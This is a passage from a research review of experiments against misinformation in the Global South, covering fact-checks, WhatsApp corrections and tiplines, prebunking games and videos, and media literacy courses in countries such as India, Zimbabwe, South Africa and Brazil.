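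The plain correction had no detectable effect on belief in false cures, and neither did the scripture on its own. Only the versions that also identified the group did better than the control, and even those did not clearly beat the plain correction. Chauchard and Badrinathan argue that the conspiracy theories were new, whereas families pass down faith in home remedies and homeopathy, so rejecting it can bring social penalties. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is small for such fine comparisons.

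With roughly 320 people in each group, the experiment would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.2 SD between two corrections. The plain correction may therefore have had a small, undetected effect on belief in false cures.

Corrections could also backfire by strengthening the false belief, but Porter and colleagues found no backfiring in any of their ten countries. Some individuals can still move away from the truth when the average moves towards it. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a study of young people in China, reports that after a fact-check of one story 41.4% of participants moved towards the truth, 44.5% did not change and 14.1% moved away from it. Most of that last group had been unsure and ended up believing the story. Some of these changes are probably noise, since people often give different answers when asked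 the same question twice. The clearest case of harm in a Southern country came from media literacy training, not a fact-check. In the Indian state of Bihar, Badrinathan (2020) found that BJP supporters who had received the training became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

### Corrections from other members of a WhatsApp group

In an encrypted chat, any correction has to come from a member. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*, tested such corrections on about 5,100 people in India. Chowdhury (2020), in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*, describes an early version of the study for BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet. The researchers recruited Hindi speakers through Facebook and showed them screenshots of nine WhatsApp conversations about politics, health and other subjects. In each, an unknown user made a claim and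 another replied with a thank-you (the control), an expression of disbelief, or a rebuttal citing a source such as the fact-checking site Alt News or the *Times of India*.

The corrections substantially reduced belief in the rumours, and an unsupported "I don't think that's true" from a stranger usually worked about as well as a rebuttal that cited a source. Party loyalty mattered less than American research would suggest. The researchers proposed that WhatsApp add a button for expressing doubt about a message, since few people will write a rebuttal to every rumour a relative forwards.

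Altay and colleagues found weaker results with real Facebook posts. In March 2021 they showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw short comments debunking four of the false posts, and others saw similar comments with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check. The table compares the comments' effects on belief with those of the professional fact-checks.

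| Correction | Fall in false belief | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks, four countries (Porter and Wood) | 0.59 of a five-point scale | 15% |
| Vaccine fact-checks, ten countries (Porter and colleagues) | 0.16 of a four-point scale | 5% |
| User comments, India (Altay and colleagues) | 0.08 to 0.16 of a four-point scale | 3% to 5% |
| User comments, Brazil (Altay and colleagues) | 0.08 to 0.10 of a four-point scale | 3% |
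| User comments, United Kingdom (Altay and colleagues) | 0.01 to 0.07 of a four-point scale | 0% to 2% |

User comments had a statistically significant effect on belief only in India, and only when they included a link. Across the three countries combined, adding a link made no significant difference. The British figures are probably the lowest because few British participants believed the false posts in the first place, although the differences between countries could also be due to chance. Altay and colleagues think that systems built into a platform, such as crowd-written notes, could work better than isolated comments.

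*Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2023) examined two large collections of real conversations from public and private groups and found that members seldom corrected each other. The Indian experiment shows what happens after someone objects, so its findings don't apply to most groups, where nobody does. A doubt button might help by making it easier and less awkward to object.

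### Messages from a trusted organisation in Zimbabwe

Fact-checkers can also reach people in private chats if those people subscribe. Mobile data is expensive in Zimbabwe, and WhatsApp accounts for close to half of the country's internet traffic, compared with 1% for Facebook. Kubatana, a civil society organisation, sends news about civil and human rights to more than 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with Kubatana for *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* during the first weeks of the country's COVID-19 lockdown, when 30% of the people they surveyed believed that drinking hot water would cure the virus.

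Kubatana's subscribers were spread over 133 broadcast lists. Each week for two weeks, the researchers randomly chose which lists would get a short message on Monday and which would get it on Saturday. One message explained how the virus spreads and why distance matters, and the other debunked fake cures. On Thursday, when only half the lists had received that week's message, Kubatana sent everyone a survey. The researchers could then compare the two halves without delaying anyone's health information by more than a few days.

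People on the Monday lists scored 0.26 SD higher on factual questions, or about seven percentage points more correct answers. The researchers also used a list experiment to test whether the messages changed behaviour, because people may not admit to breaking a lockdown. Some respondents saw four harmless activities and said only how many they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting friends or family. If the first group reports 2.00 activities on average and the second 2.37, about 37% of people must have made a visit, though nobody has said whether they did.

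By this method, 37% of people who had not yet received the message had made a visit, compared with 7% of those who had. A fall of 30 points after one or two WhatsApp messages seems too large to take at face value. Only 868 people answered the survey, so each of the four groups had a little over 200 people. If the number of activities has a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is around 27 points either way, so the true fall could be as small as a few points or as large as 50 or more.

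The larger problem is that the people who answered Kubatana's survey were probably the ones who read its messages. The response rate was 2% in the first week and 1% in the second. Respondents had also chosen to subscribe to a human rights organisation, and Bowles and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to other Zimbabweans. The experiment shows that a trusted organisation can teach its attentive subscribers something over WhatsApp, but not how many of the other 26,000 read the messages.

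Trust probably matters here in a way that the screenshot experiments miss. Changing the name on a message from a stranger does not reproduce the confidence that Kubatana earned over years, which is why its readers have its number. Trust may help a source more by getting its messages opened than by making them more persuasive. Subscribers still have limits. When Kubatana tripled its usual number of messages for the study, only four people unsubscribed, but even that was highly unusual for the organisation.

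### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

Bowles, Larreguy and Liu later ran a much longer experiment with Kevin Croke, John Marshall and Africa Check. They discuss it in *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview published by EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments. They advertised on Facebook for adults who used WhatsApp and understood English, and 8,947 people qualified. The average participant was 28, and most lived in cities. For six months, Africa Check sent most participants three fact-checks every two weeks and sent a control group none.

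The fact-checks came in four formats. The first was a text message with one sentence on each claim and a link to the full article. The second was a podcast of six to eight minutes in which two presenters explained in a lively way how they had checked each claim. The third was a version of the podcast cut to four to six minutes. The fourth was the long podcast with added sympathy for listeners who had believed a rumour out of fear or worry about their families.

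The researchers also used payments to encourage people to follow the fact-checks. Everyone could take a short monthly quiz and earned more if they got most of the answers right. The quiz was about the fact-checks for 83% of the people receiving them and about popular culture for everyone else, which gave the latter group no financial reason to read or listen to the fact-checks.

The payments made a big difference. Among people quizzed on the fact-checks, the chance of correctly answering a question about recent ones rose from 40% to 50%. People who received the same fact-checks but were quizzed on popular culture learned significantly less, and their ability to tell true from false barely improved. Some interest outlasted the payments. When they ended, 75% of the control group asked to keep receiving the podcast, and the share was 14 percentage points higher among people who had taken the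 fact-check quizzes. But signing up for a free podcast is easy, and people who do so may not listen to it.

Readers of the text messages clicked on only about 11% of the links, but the messages still worked because they contained the verdict. In Zimbabwe, four times as many people answered the survey inside WhatsApp as on a web page. Where data is expensive, a fact-check that requires people to open a browser will lose most of its audience.

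After six months, the researchers asked all participants about claims that Africa Check had not covered. People who got the fact-check quiz were 0.06 SD better at telling true stories from false ones and 0.11 SD more sceptical of four well-known conspiracy theories. They became more doubtful of false stories but not of true ones, so they seem to have learned something from the fact-checks about judging claims in general. The text messages and the sympathetic podcast improved discernment most. The long podcast that Africa Check normally sends did not clearly improve it.

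These gains are small for six months of effort, and they came only with paid quizzes. Only 4,543 people completed the final survey, and they had taken 88% of the quizzes on average. Dropout rates were about the same in every group, so the comparison is still fair, but the people who stayed were probably easier to reach than most South Africans. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only an effect in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach.

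The fact-checks had less influence on habits. People did not change where they got their news, and they did not report verifying claims more often, but when they did, they turned to Africa Check more and to traditional media less. Those who received text messages or the sympathetic podcast said they shared slightly less of what they saw on social media, by about 0.11 standard deviations.

The text messages also made people more willing to follow COVID-19 rules, by 0.16 SD, and the fact-checks overall made people slightly more favourable towards the government. The shift towards the government is unsurprising, since many of the claims Africa Check debunked were lurid stories about official corruption or incompetence. It could be awkward for fact-checkers in countries where people suspect them of working for the state, because even an honest fact-checker who debunks rumours about ministers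 will often appear to be defending them.

Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, count three field studies in which subscriptions to fact-checks, by text, WhatsApp or newspaper, made people less susceptible to misinformation. They add that such measures demand a lot from users, who have to want them. Rewording fact-checks might attract more readers at no cost. A fact-checker can write "it is false that the vaccine contains a microchip" or, with the same meaning, "it is true that the vaccine contains no microchip". *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, a study in four countries, found that people engage more with the second kind.

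### How a WhatsApp tipline works

Subscribers receive the fact-checks that an organisation has chosen, which may have nothing to do with the rumours in their own family chats. A tipline is a WhatsApp number run by a fact-checking organisation, to which users can forward any message they doubt, so they choose what to ask about. This works despite encryption because users send their own copy of the message.

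Software then compares the message with claims the organisation has already checked. For text, it usually converts each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages that have similar meanings, and looks for the closest match. This can find the same rumour in different words and sometimes in another language. For pictures, it computes a short fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or compresses the image. Voice notes need transcribing first, which is harder in languages with little training data.

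If a message closely matches an existing fact-check, the tipline sends that fact-check back almost at once. Otherwise, the message joins a queue, and a person decides whether it is worth investigating. That can take hours or days, and many messages never get an answer. The organisation has to decide how close a match must be, because loose matching gives some people a verdict on a different claim, while strict matching leaves people waiting for answers that already exist. A chatbot could write a new reply without the queue, but nobody would have checked the answer.

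How many people a tipline reaches depends on users' behaviour as much as on its software. Suppose 1,000 people see a rumour, 100 doubt it, 10 of those know the number and forward the message, and the tipline has a matching fact-check for 6. It has directly reached only 6 people, all of whom already doubted the rumour. The 900 who believed it had no reason to ask, so the tipline reaches them only if one of the 6 posts the reply in the group. Garimella's finding that members seldom correct each other suggests this will not happen often.

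Tiplines may still be more useful than these numbers imply. They show fact-checkers which rumours are going round in private chats, which helps fact-checkers choose what to check and what to send to subscribers. In the South African experiment, people who received regular fact-checks also turned to Africa Check more often when they wanted to verify something, which suggests that demand for fact-checks can grow.

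### Who pays for fact-checks

Every method of delivery needs a supply of fact-checks, but Ncube and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that fact-checking networks in the Global South lack sustainable funding and often work in polarised places where trust is low. They name Africa Check, the Arab Fact-Checkers Network and LatamChequea among the organisations that verify information and promote literacy.

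Technology companies have been an important source of money and readers for fact-checkers. Under Facebook's scheme, accredited organisations rate posts, and the company uses the ratings to decide whether and how to label them. As platforms roll these partnerships back, fact-checkers lose income and their most automatic way of reaching people, so they have to rely more on subscriptions and tiplines, which only interested people use.

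Newsrooms are badly placed to fund more fact-checking. Google and Meta take between 60% and 80% of digital advertising revenue in Latin America, according to Ncube and colleagues, which leaves less for newspapers that might run fact-checking desks. Charitable foundations pay for some of the work, as Luminate did for the four-country experiment, but project grants do not cover a newsroom's running costs. Governments could pay, but fact-checkers who depend on state funding will find it harder to scrutinise the state. Some governments are openly hostile to fact-checkers. Blair and colleagues report that the Indian government intensely scrutinised the fact-checker Alt News for its attempts to debunk rumours, including some about Muslims spreading COVID-19.

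Funding cuts mainly reduce the number of claims that fact-checkers can investigate. Sending a finished fact-check to another thousand phones costs little, but establishing whether a video shows what its caption claims can take a journalist days. With fewer finished checks, a tipline can match fewer of the claims people send in, and its queue grows. Rumours in smaller languages are likely to wait longest, because fewer people would read the fact-check and the cost is harder to justify.

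## Prebunking

Prebunking teaches people about misinformation before they encounter it. Fact-checkers deal with one claim at a time, and most rumours have spread by the time they are checked. A single lesson on the manipulation techniques used in rumours might also cover many claims, which would help countries with few fact-checkers and many languages.

### How inoculation works

In McGuire's inoculation theory, the warning matters because people who feel safe see no reason to prepare a defence. The weakened example then gives them a counter-argument to use against the full-strength version.

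A prebunk against a single claim might warn voters before polling day that they will probably hear that voting machines switch votes, and then explain how officials test the machines. Its writers have to guess the rumour correctly, which isn't necessary for a prebunk against a manipulation technique. For example, a lesson on emotional language might show an invented message about "evil doctors" doing "horrible" things to babies, and explain that such words make readers angry before they have had time to think.

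The technique lesson doesn't tell people which claims are true. Jon Roozenbeek, a Cambridge psychologist who helped design several of these lessons, calls them "source agnostic" in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*. This could be an advantage where people distrust the government and the press.

But for prebunking to work, people have to follow the game or video, including its jokes, see the general idea behind the example, and notice it weeks later in a message on another subject, perhaps from a cousin they trust. Even then, spotting the technique often won't help them judge the claim, because an accurate report of a famine may be full of emotional language and a false cure can arrive in a calm, loving voice note. In 2024, Pennycook and colleagues reported that inoculation improved people's ability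 to tell accurate from inaccurate content when combined with an accuracy prompt, but not on its own.

### The Western record

The best-known early lesson was Bad News, an online game in which players pretend to be a fake-news tycoon and learn the tricks by using them. Early studies found that players rated misinformation as less reliable after playing. *Find the Fake* (Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 SD and raised that of accurate information by 0.20 SD.

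In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of the most cited studies of the games. According to Blair and colleagues, four showed no improvement in players' ability to tell true news from false, and the fifth was inconclusive. Players had instead become more likely to call any news item false.

Short videos reach more people than games do. *'Prebunking' on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) describes a campaign that showed five videos as adverts to five million people, one million of whom watched them. Viewers were about 5% better than a control group at recognising the technique they had been shown when asked one test question within a day. The videos use popular culture, such as a *Star Wars* scene to explain false dilemmas, so they suit people who know the films.

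More recent results are mixed. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video on emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. The treatment group did 21 percentage points better on a quiz than the control group, and a benefit was still detectable five months later. But only 806 people answered the quiz, and they may have been unusually attentive. In one set of tests in *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025), only the video on the straw man fallacy improved discernment, while a video on moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust relevant content in general.

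It is harder to show that prebunking affects what people share. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, found no effect in two field studies. They think this is likely because many people in the treatment groups never took in the treatment. If platforms struggle to deliver prebunking in the North, delivering it on an encrypted app will hardly be easier.

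### A game that failed in northern India

Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) ran the most discouraging test in the Global South, described in *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*. Their game, Join this Group, makes the player an undercover investigator looking into misinformation. They recruited 757 people door to door in north India and lent them phones and tablets. About 74% lived in rural areas, and all could read. Participants read WhatsApp conversations containing misinformation and said how reliable each one was, how confident they felt and whether they would share it.

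The game had no significant effect on any of the three answers. With roughly 380 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.14 SD, so the trial was large enough to detect the average effect in the meta-analysis (0.36 SD) but could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 SD.

Another Indian trial had a slightly better result with the original Bad News game. In *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023) tested the game on English-speaking students, who became better at spotting impersonation and conspiracy theories. The gains were small, and the students were unlike most Indians.

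### Games on WhatsApp and WeChat

Dugas and colleagues at the World Bank worked with Jordan's health ministry on a WhatsApp chatbot game. In late 2022 they recruited adults through Facebook adverts, offering a chance to win about $100. They assigned 4,150 people to groups, and 2,851 finished. Players read messages from invented characters and said which ones were spreading misinformation. The three lessons covered emotional appeals, false experts and doctored documents or images.

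The full game mixed misleading messages with fair ones, while the short game had only misleading ones. A third group received infographics on the same subjects. The table compares each group with people who received infographics about road safety.

| | Full game | Short game | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to complete | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Rating misleading headlines as misinformation | +0.16 SD | +0.31 SD | no detectable change |
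| Rating fair headlines as misinformation | −0.22 SD | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Discernment | +0.29 SD | +0.14 SD | no detectable change |
| Willingness to share a misleading headline | −0.30 SD | −0.33 SD | no clear change |
| Willingness to share a fair headline | no detectable change | −0.26 SD | no clear change |

The short game made people more cautious about all messages, much as Bad News seems to have done. Players of the full game learned to recognise fair messages as well as misleading ones, so practising on both probably reduces the problem that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham identified. Adding fair examples makes the game about three minutes longer.

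Dugas and colleagues tested people immediately after the game, so the results do not show whether the skill lasted. They also wrote the headlines to fit the techniques and asked whether each one used a "misinformation technique". This measures how well people learned the lesson, which is easier than judging a real rumour. The lesson on fake experts still applies when a machine writes the quote, but the lesson on doctored images may become outdated sooner than the other two because AI tools can now produce pictures without visible flaws.

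Indonesian designers also imitated WhatsApp. *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information* (2024) reports that a WhatsApp-style game made players more resistant to false headlines and less willing to share them, without changing how they treated factual ones. Players' self-rated media literacy did not improve. *Advancing Media Literacy in Indonesia* (2021), by Moonshot, a company that works on online harms, describes an earlier game styled as a family group chat, where over 70% of Indonesians' WhatsApp activity takes place. Moonshot planned to show the game only to people who were searching for or engaging with disinformation. This would help with reach, because the people who most need a game about fake news are probably not the ones who volunteer to play it.

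A Chinese game on WeChat worked at first, but Blair and colleagues report that its effect was gone a week later.

### Influencer videos in India

Google chose India for a large prebunking campaign after running its first ones in Europe. Entrepreneur reported plans for material in Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, and quoted a Google research manager who saw the campaign as a chance to study the method in a non-Western market.

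The fullest evaluation of Indian videos is *Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking*. The researchers made five funny live-action videos with a well-known Indian influencer, each about a trick common on Indian social media:

- Spoofing is pretending to be a trusted source.
- Decontextualisation is presenting real material, such as an old photograph, as something else.
- The perfect solution fallacy is rejecting a measure because it does not solve the whole problem.
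- Emotional manipulation and scapegoating work much as their names suggest.

The researchers tested whether viewers could identify these tricks in news and social media posts. They ran an online pilot with 547 people, two field studies with 4,272 and 1,676, and a YouTube study with 129,710. Some results were significant, but the videos did not consistently improve people's ability to spot the tricks. With so many participants, low statistical power is an unlikely reason.

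The researchers then held focus groups with 33 people and ran another randomised trial with 827. Most viewers found the videos very entertaining and useful, but they found the test, which asked them to rate a series of social media posts, strange. Some may have learned something the test did not detect. Or they may have enjoyed the videos and learned little, since the 16-country experiment found that people's ratings of a measure are a poor guide to its effect.

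### Why the Indian game may have failed

Harjani and colleagues blame a mix of inexperience with digital devices and poor cultural fit. Panizza, Camminga and colleagues (2025) address both in *Adopt a cultural-historical perspective to adapt misinformation interventions*.

Unfamiliar phones and tablets probably made the game harder, but they don't explain the whole result. Players had to type a password, and the researchers found no effect even among those who typed it correctly. Facebook's tips also had no detectable effect in villages in Uttar Pradesh, where interviewers read everything aloud.

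Harjani and colleagues suspect that the adaptation weakened the game, because players of Join this Group investigate people who use the tricks, whereas players of Bad News practise the tricks themselves. Iyengar and colleagues found small gains with the unadapted version, which fits this explanation, but their students differed from the villagers in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

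Adaptation can help. The research group DDIA found that culturally tailored videos did better than others among Latinos in the United States. The designers of the vaccine game Cranky Uncle adapted it for East Africa by redrawing its health workers, replacing American expressions and adding factual explanations to its lessons in logic. Cook, Njomo and colleagues piloted this version in Kenya and Uganda (*Improving vaccine attitudes and misinformation resistance through gamification*).

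A single session may have been too short to have an effect, but this explanation is weaker. Ten minutes were enough to produce a measurable gain in Jordan, and too little training would more easily explain why an effect fades, as it did in China, than why it never appears. Still, people with little schooling may need more practice before they learn anything, and teenagers in Bihar did benefit from a classroom course that lasted months.

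The manipulation techniques that prebunking teaches people to spot may also be a poor match for local falsehoods. When an aunt recommends a false cure that her family has trusted for generations, she believes in it, so there is no trick to detect. A poor match can't be the whole explanation, because the influencer videos covered tricks that the researchers had picked for India and still produced no consistent gain.

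Panizza and colleagues suggest that schooling matters more than any of this. They draw on the Soviet psychologists Vygotsky and Luria, who argued that people learn at school to reason about statements apart from their own experience. Luria told unschooled Uzbek farmers that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. One replied that he didn't know, because he had never left his own region. A lesson on persuasion techniques requires similar abstraction, since people have to ignore what a message is about and examine how it persuades.

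The theory is untested here, and Panizza and colleagues say that some of them disagree with parts of Vygotsky's philosophy. The people in Harjani's trial could also read, unlike many of Luria's farmers. A simpler explanation is that school gives people practice at answering odd questions from strangers. Luria's farmer may have thought it foolish to give an opinion on a place he had never seen, and a villager may feel the same about rating a screenshot of someone else's chat. This explanation has the best direct support, because participants told the influencer team about the difficulty. If it is right, both Indian studies understate what people learned, though not necessarily by much.

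Panizza and colleagues also see a broader tendency for measures designed for online use to do worse the less participants resemble a typical online sample. One exception is a mock radio news broadcast, which reduced support for vigilantism in India and Pakistan. It used a familiar medium and did not ask listeners to learn a technique for spotting false news.

### Long programmes and local newsrooms

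Blair and colleagues conclude that prebunking in the Global South tends to work best over long periods and in partnership with local news organisations. They base this on seven studies:

| Country | What people received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months | Better discernment |
| Brazil | A newspaper subscription and an email | Less belief in rumours |
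| India | Weekly fact-checks and stories in a special app | Better discernment, slightly more doubt of true news |
| India | One hour of media literacy training | No effect after two weeks |
| India | The Bad News game | Small gains among students |
| India | Join this Group | No effect |
| China | A game on WeChat | Effect gone after a week |

The long-running programmes in South Africa and India told people whether particular claims were true. This is closer to subscribing to fact-checks than to inoculation, although it may teach people to doubt similar claims later. The lessons built on inoculation theory were short games. The comparison therefore can't show whether the longer programmes did better because they were longer or because they gave people facts instead of lessons about tricks. Schooling also complicates the comparison. Panizza and colleagues note that 83% of the Indian app's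 users were college graduates, compared with 5% of the region's population.

Pereira and colleagues tested a short programme in Brazil. They surveyed 1,000 members of an online panel during São Paulo's mayoral election in November 2020. They offered 575 of them a free three-month subscription to *Folha de São Paulo*, Brazil's largest newspaper, and a week later sent them an email. The email warned about false news during the election, linked to an article on the newspaper's fact-checking tools and listed eight steps for spotting fake news. The other 425 received nothing. One to two weeks after the email, Pereira and colleagues asked 731 of the 1,000 whether four rumours were true.

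The intent-to-treat estimate was a fall of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a rumour out of four. Only 304 people had opened the email or registered with the newspaper. If the treatment affected nobody else, they must have rejected, on average, nearly one extra rumour out of four, a large effect for one email. The two groups differed somewhat before the treatment, and more people dropped out of the treated group. Pereira and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for the initial differences, but the true effect may be smaller.

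A cleaner version of the study in early 2022 tested only the email, with 1,037 people. Belief in false rumours fell by less than in the first study, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Belief in true news did not change, and discernment improved. This is decent evidence that a short warning with tips can help Brazilians who answer online surveys, at least for a few weeks.

It is hard to tell from these results how much the newspaper contributed. Only 66 of the 575 people activated the subscription, so most of the effect in 2020 must have come from something else, probably the email. The smaller effect in 2022 might reflect the lack of a partnership with *Folha* or the survey's timing outside an election campaign. In the rest of the Brazilian evidence, people received the message before a specific claim. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) found in *Prebunking and Credible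 Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* that warning people about false claims of election fraud increased their trust in elections in both Brazil and the United States.

*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026), which reports an experiment with AI-made health videos, gives much the same account of the earlier evidence as Blair and colleagues. In a short summary of previous work, it says that most field experiments in South Asia had disappointing results and attributes the successes to "dose and source". Its examples of success are the Bihar classroom course and Kubatana's WhatsApp messages in Zimbabwe, neither of which was a prebunking game or video.

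Repetition probably helps a lesson last. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research in which the best predictor of later resistance to misinformation was how much people remembered, and reminders generally extended the effect. A local newspaper or radio station could supply such reminders cheaply, because its audience comes back every day.

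## Media literacy training

Media literacy courses that run for weeks include repetition by design. Governments have adopted them faster than researchers have tested them. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reports that in 2022 and 2023 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ran 26 programmes, at a cost of just under $5 million, in 59 countries and regions, 54 of them in the Global South.

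Media literacy training mostly assumes that people need to be taught to recognise falsehoods, whereas accuracy prompts assume they already can. Training should help more than prompts where many people lack this skill. But most trials have offered only a few minutes of training, while school programmes last for weeks or years. Some researchers therefore suspect that results in the South have been disappointing because participants received too little training.

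### Videos of three and four minutes

Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa (2022), in *Reducing Misinformation in a Polarized Context*, tested a four-minute video about online misinformation in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, where two civil wars have set northerners against southerners. Interviewers recruited 2,919 people aged 18 to 30. Half watched the video and half watched one of similar length about opening a bank account and saving money. Two to six weeks later, 1,891 of them judged 12 news stories in an online survey. On average they did about as well as if they had guessed, and the misinformation video made no difference.

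Gottlieb and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people in a divided country want to believe stories that flatter their own side, so knowing how to spot a fake helps little. To test this, they also gave some participants a five-minute recording aimed at their motives. In one recording, an actor posing as someone from the other region described a personal hardship, and listeners became better at telling true stories from false ones. In another, a famous comedian talked about being a positive influence. This did not improve listeners' judgement, but it made them less willing to share misinformation. A third recording, in which people from the listener's own region described friendly dealings with the other one, made judgement slightly worse.

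The case for motives is weaker than the first two results suggest. Gottlieb and colleagues expected the recordings to work by reducing hostility between the groups, but found no evidence of this. Some effects also lost statistical significance in alternative analyses.

*Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (Ali and Qazi, 2021) tested a three-minute video with 750 social media users from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods of Lahore, Pakistan. Interviewers visited them at home, showed them screenshots of true and false stories and played a recording of each in Urdu. A third of the participants then watched the video, which told them to distrust missing or unknown sources, look for sloppy language and altered images, and be wary of wording meant to provoke. The video had no detectable effect on their judgement of new stories about a week later or several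 weeks after that.

Another third watched the same video, and the interviewer then told them whether they had been right about each of the three false stories they had just judged and pointed out what could have given it away. This group became 0.14 SD better at identifying false stories. They also rejected slightly more true ones, though not significantly, so the gain across all stories was only 0.076 SD. In the published version of the paper, Ali and Qazi (2023) put the overall gain at 3.3 percentage points.

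The feedback added teaching time, but it also let people learn from their own mistakes, which may matter more. Afterwards, they were more likely to explain their verdicts by citing a problem with the source, and less likely to cite what they already believed.

Ali and Qazi chose these neighbourhoods to reach people with weak digital skills, but the training helped those with the strongest skills most. Among people with high digital literacy, the effect on identifying false stories was almost twice the average effect, while among those with low digital literacy it was 0.07 SD and not statistically significant. Men gained more than women, who became more suspicious of true stories as well. The women had as many years of schooling as the men, and more of them could read English online, but fewer knew how to search the web or connect to Wi-Fi.

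### An hour at home in Gaya

Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a longer lesson in Gaya, a city in the Indian state of Bihar, during the 2019 general election. The 1,224 participants were adults with their own phone, working internet and WhatsApp. Only about one household in five had anyone who qualified. Interviewers taught two-thirds of the participants to trace where a photograph came from and to use the fact-checking site Alt News. They also explained why four political rumours were false and left a flyer with six tips. The remaining participants learned about plastic pollution. Two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average at identifying false stories.

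Reviewers often cite this trial as an example of intensive training that failed, but it gave the training little chance to show an effect. The lesson took only part of a 45- to 60-minute visit that also included a survey. Participants correctly identified 9.9 of the 12 false stories on average, which left room to improve on only about two. The test contained just two true stories, so it was a poor measure of discernment. Participants also had to judge the stories on the spot, which did not test skills people use on their phones, such as tracing a photograph.

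The average also does not show the harm to BJP supporters, because other participants improved. Badrinathan attributes this difference to motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's side. An election probably strengthens this habit.

### Four months of classes in rural Bihar

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a course much more like those governments run. Jeevika, a rural development agency of the Bihar state government, worked with them and offered families a free certificate course for children in grades 8 to 12. About 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 signed up in 583 villages. The researchers randomly assigned about half the villages to classes on misinformation and the rest to classes in conversational English. Pupils learned their subject only at the first session, so it could not affect who enrolled.

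The control group took English classes as a placebo, so both groups spent time with a teacher and classmates and worked towards a government certificate. If the control group had stayed at home, any difference between the groups might have come from those things.

Each course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, after school, in community libraries. The misinformation sessions were:

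- The first explained what misinformation is and the harm it does, using Indian examples such as rumours that put people off vaccines.
- The second dealt with bias, both in the news media and in people's own thinking.
- The third covered how to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to pass it on.
- The fourth was about vaccines and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. Pupils acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeats one.

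The teachers taught pupils to ask who is qualified to speak on a subject, such as a community health worker on health, and did not recommend particular news outlets. Between sessions, pupils did homework that included discussions with their families. They attended three of the four sessions on average, and the estimates below are intent-to-treat.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
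|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | +0.32 SD | +0.26 SD |
| Telling true political claims from false ones | not asked | +0.31 SD |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | not asked | +0.27 SD |
| Choosing which health claims to share | +0.21 SD | not reported |
| Trusting reliable sources over unreliable ones | +0.21 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Health preferences, such as trust in vaccines | +0.21 SD | not reported |
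| Taking part in efforts against misinformation | no overall effect | not reported |

Pupils rated eight health claims in the first survey, and only two had come up in class, so most of the gain can't be recall. The course reduced belief in all four false claims, most of all in the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19. Pupils also became slightly more doubtful of true claims, but this effect had disappeared four months later.

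The test may understate how suspicious pupils became, because almost everyone already believed its true claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A pupil who had merely grown warier of news would still accept those. The political claims are more convincing evidence of a general skill, since they came from the 2024 election campaign, after the classes had ended, and the teachers had avoided politics. Pupils who had taken the course were less likely to believe the false political claims and no less likely to believe the true ones.

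Parents surprisingly gained as much as the pupils, even though they did not attend the training. They may have learned from the summary sheets that pupils brought home or from the family discussions. Some pupils may also have helped their parents with the answers, since the researchers ran this survey by phone. Amar and colleagues could not reliably detect gains among parents in anything other than judging health claims.

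To see whether pupils would act on what they had learned, the researchers invited them to become "truth ambassadors", who would help local government dispel rumours in a crisis. They also offered pupils a subscription to either a Hindi newspaper or an entertainment magazine. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Only boys became more willing to be ambassadors, although boys and girls improved equally at judging claims. In an interview with the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Badrinathan said that girls in many places face worse consequences for speaking up in public. Pupils also said they would be less likely to share a friend's false claim, but were no more likely to correct the friend.

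Amar and colleagues found no sign that the course worked differently for supporters of different parties. Their agreement with the state government barred them from asking about party support, so they estimated each household's party from what 1,664 local leaders told them about how each caste voted. This measure is too crude to rule out a backlash like the one in Gaya, and the course avoided the subject that had provoked that backlash.

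### Was every earlier trial a failure?

Amar and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that every earlier media literacy trial in the Global South had produced null results. Their own paper lists Ali and Qazi's trial, in which the group that received feedback improved, and reports a gain of 0.11 SD from Facebook-style tips among Indians online.

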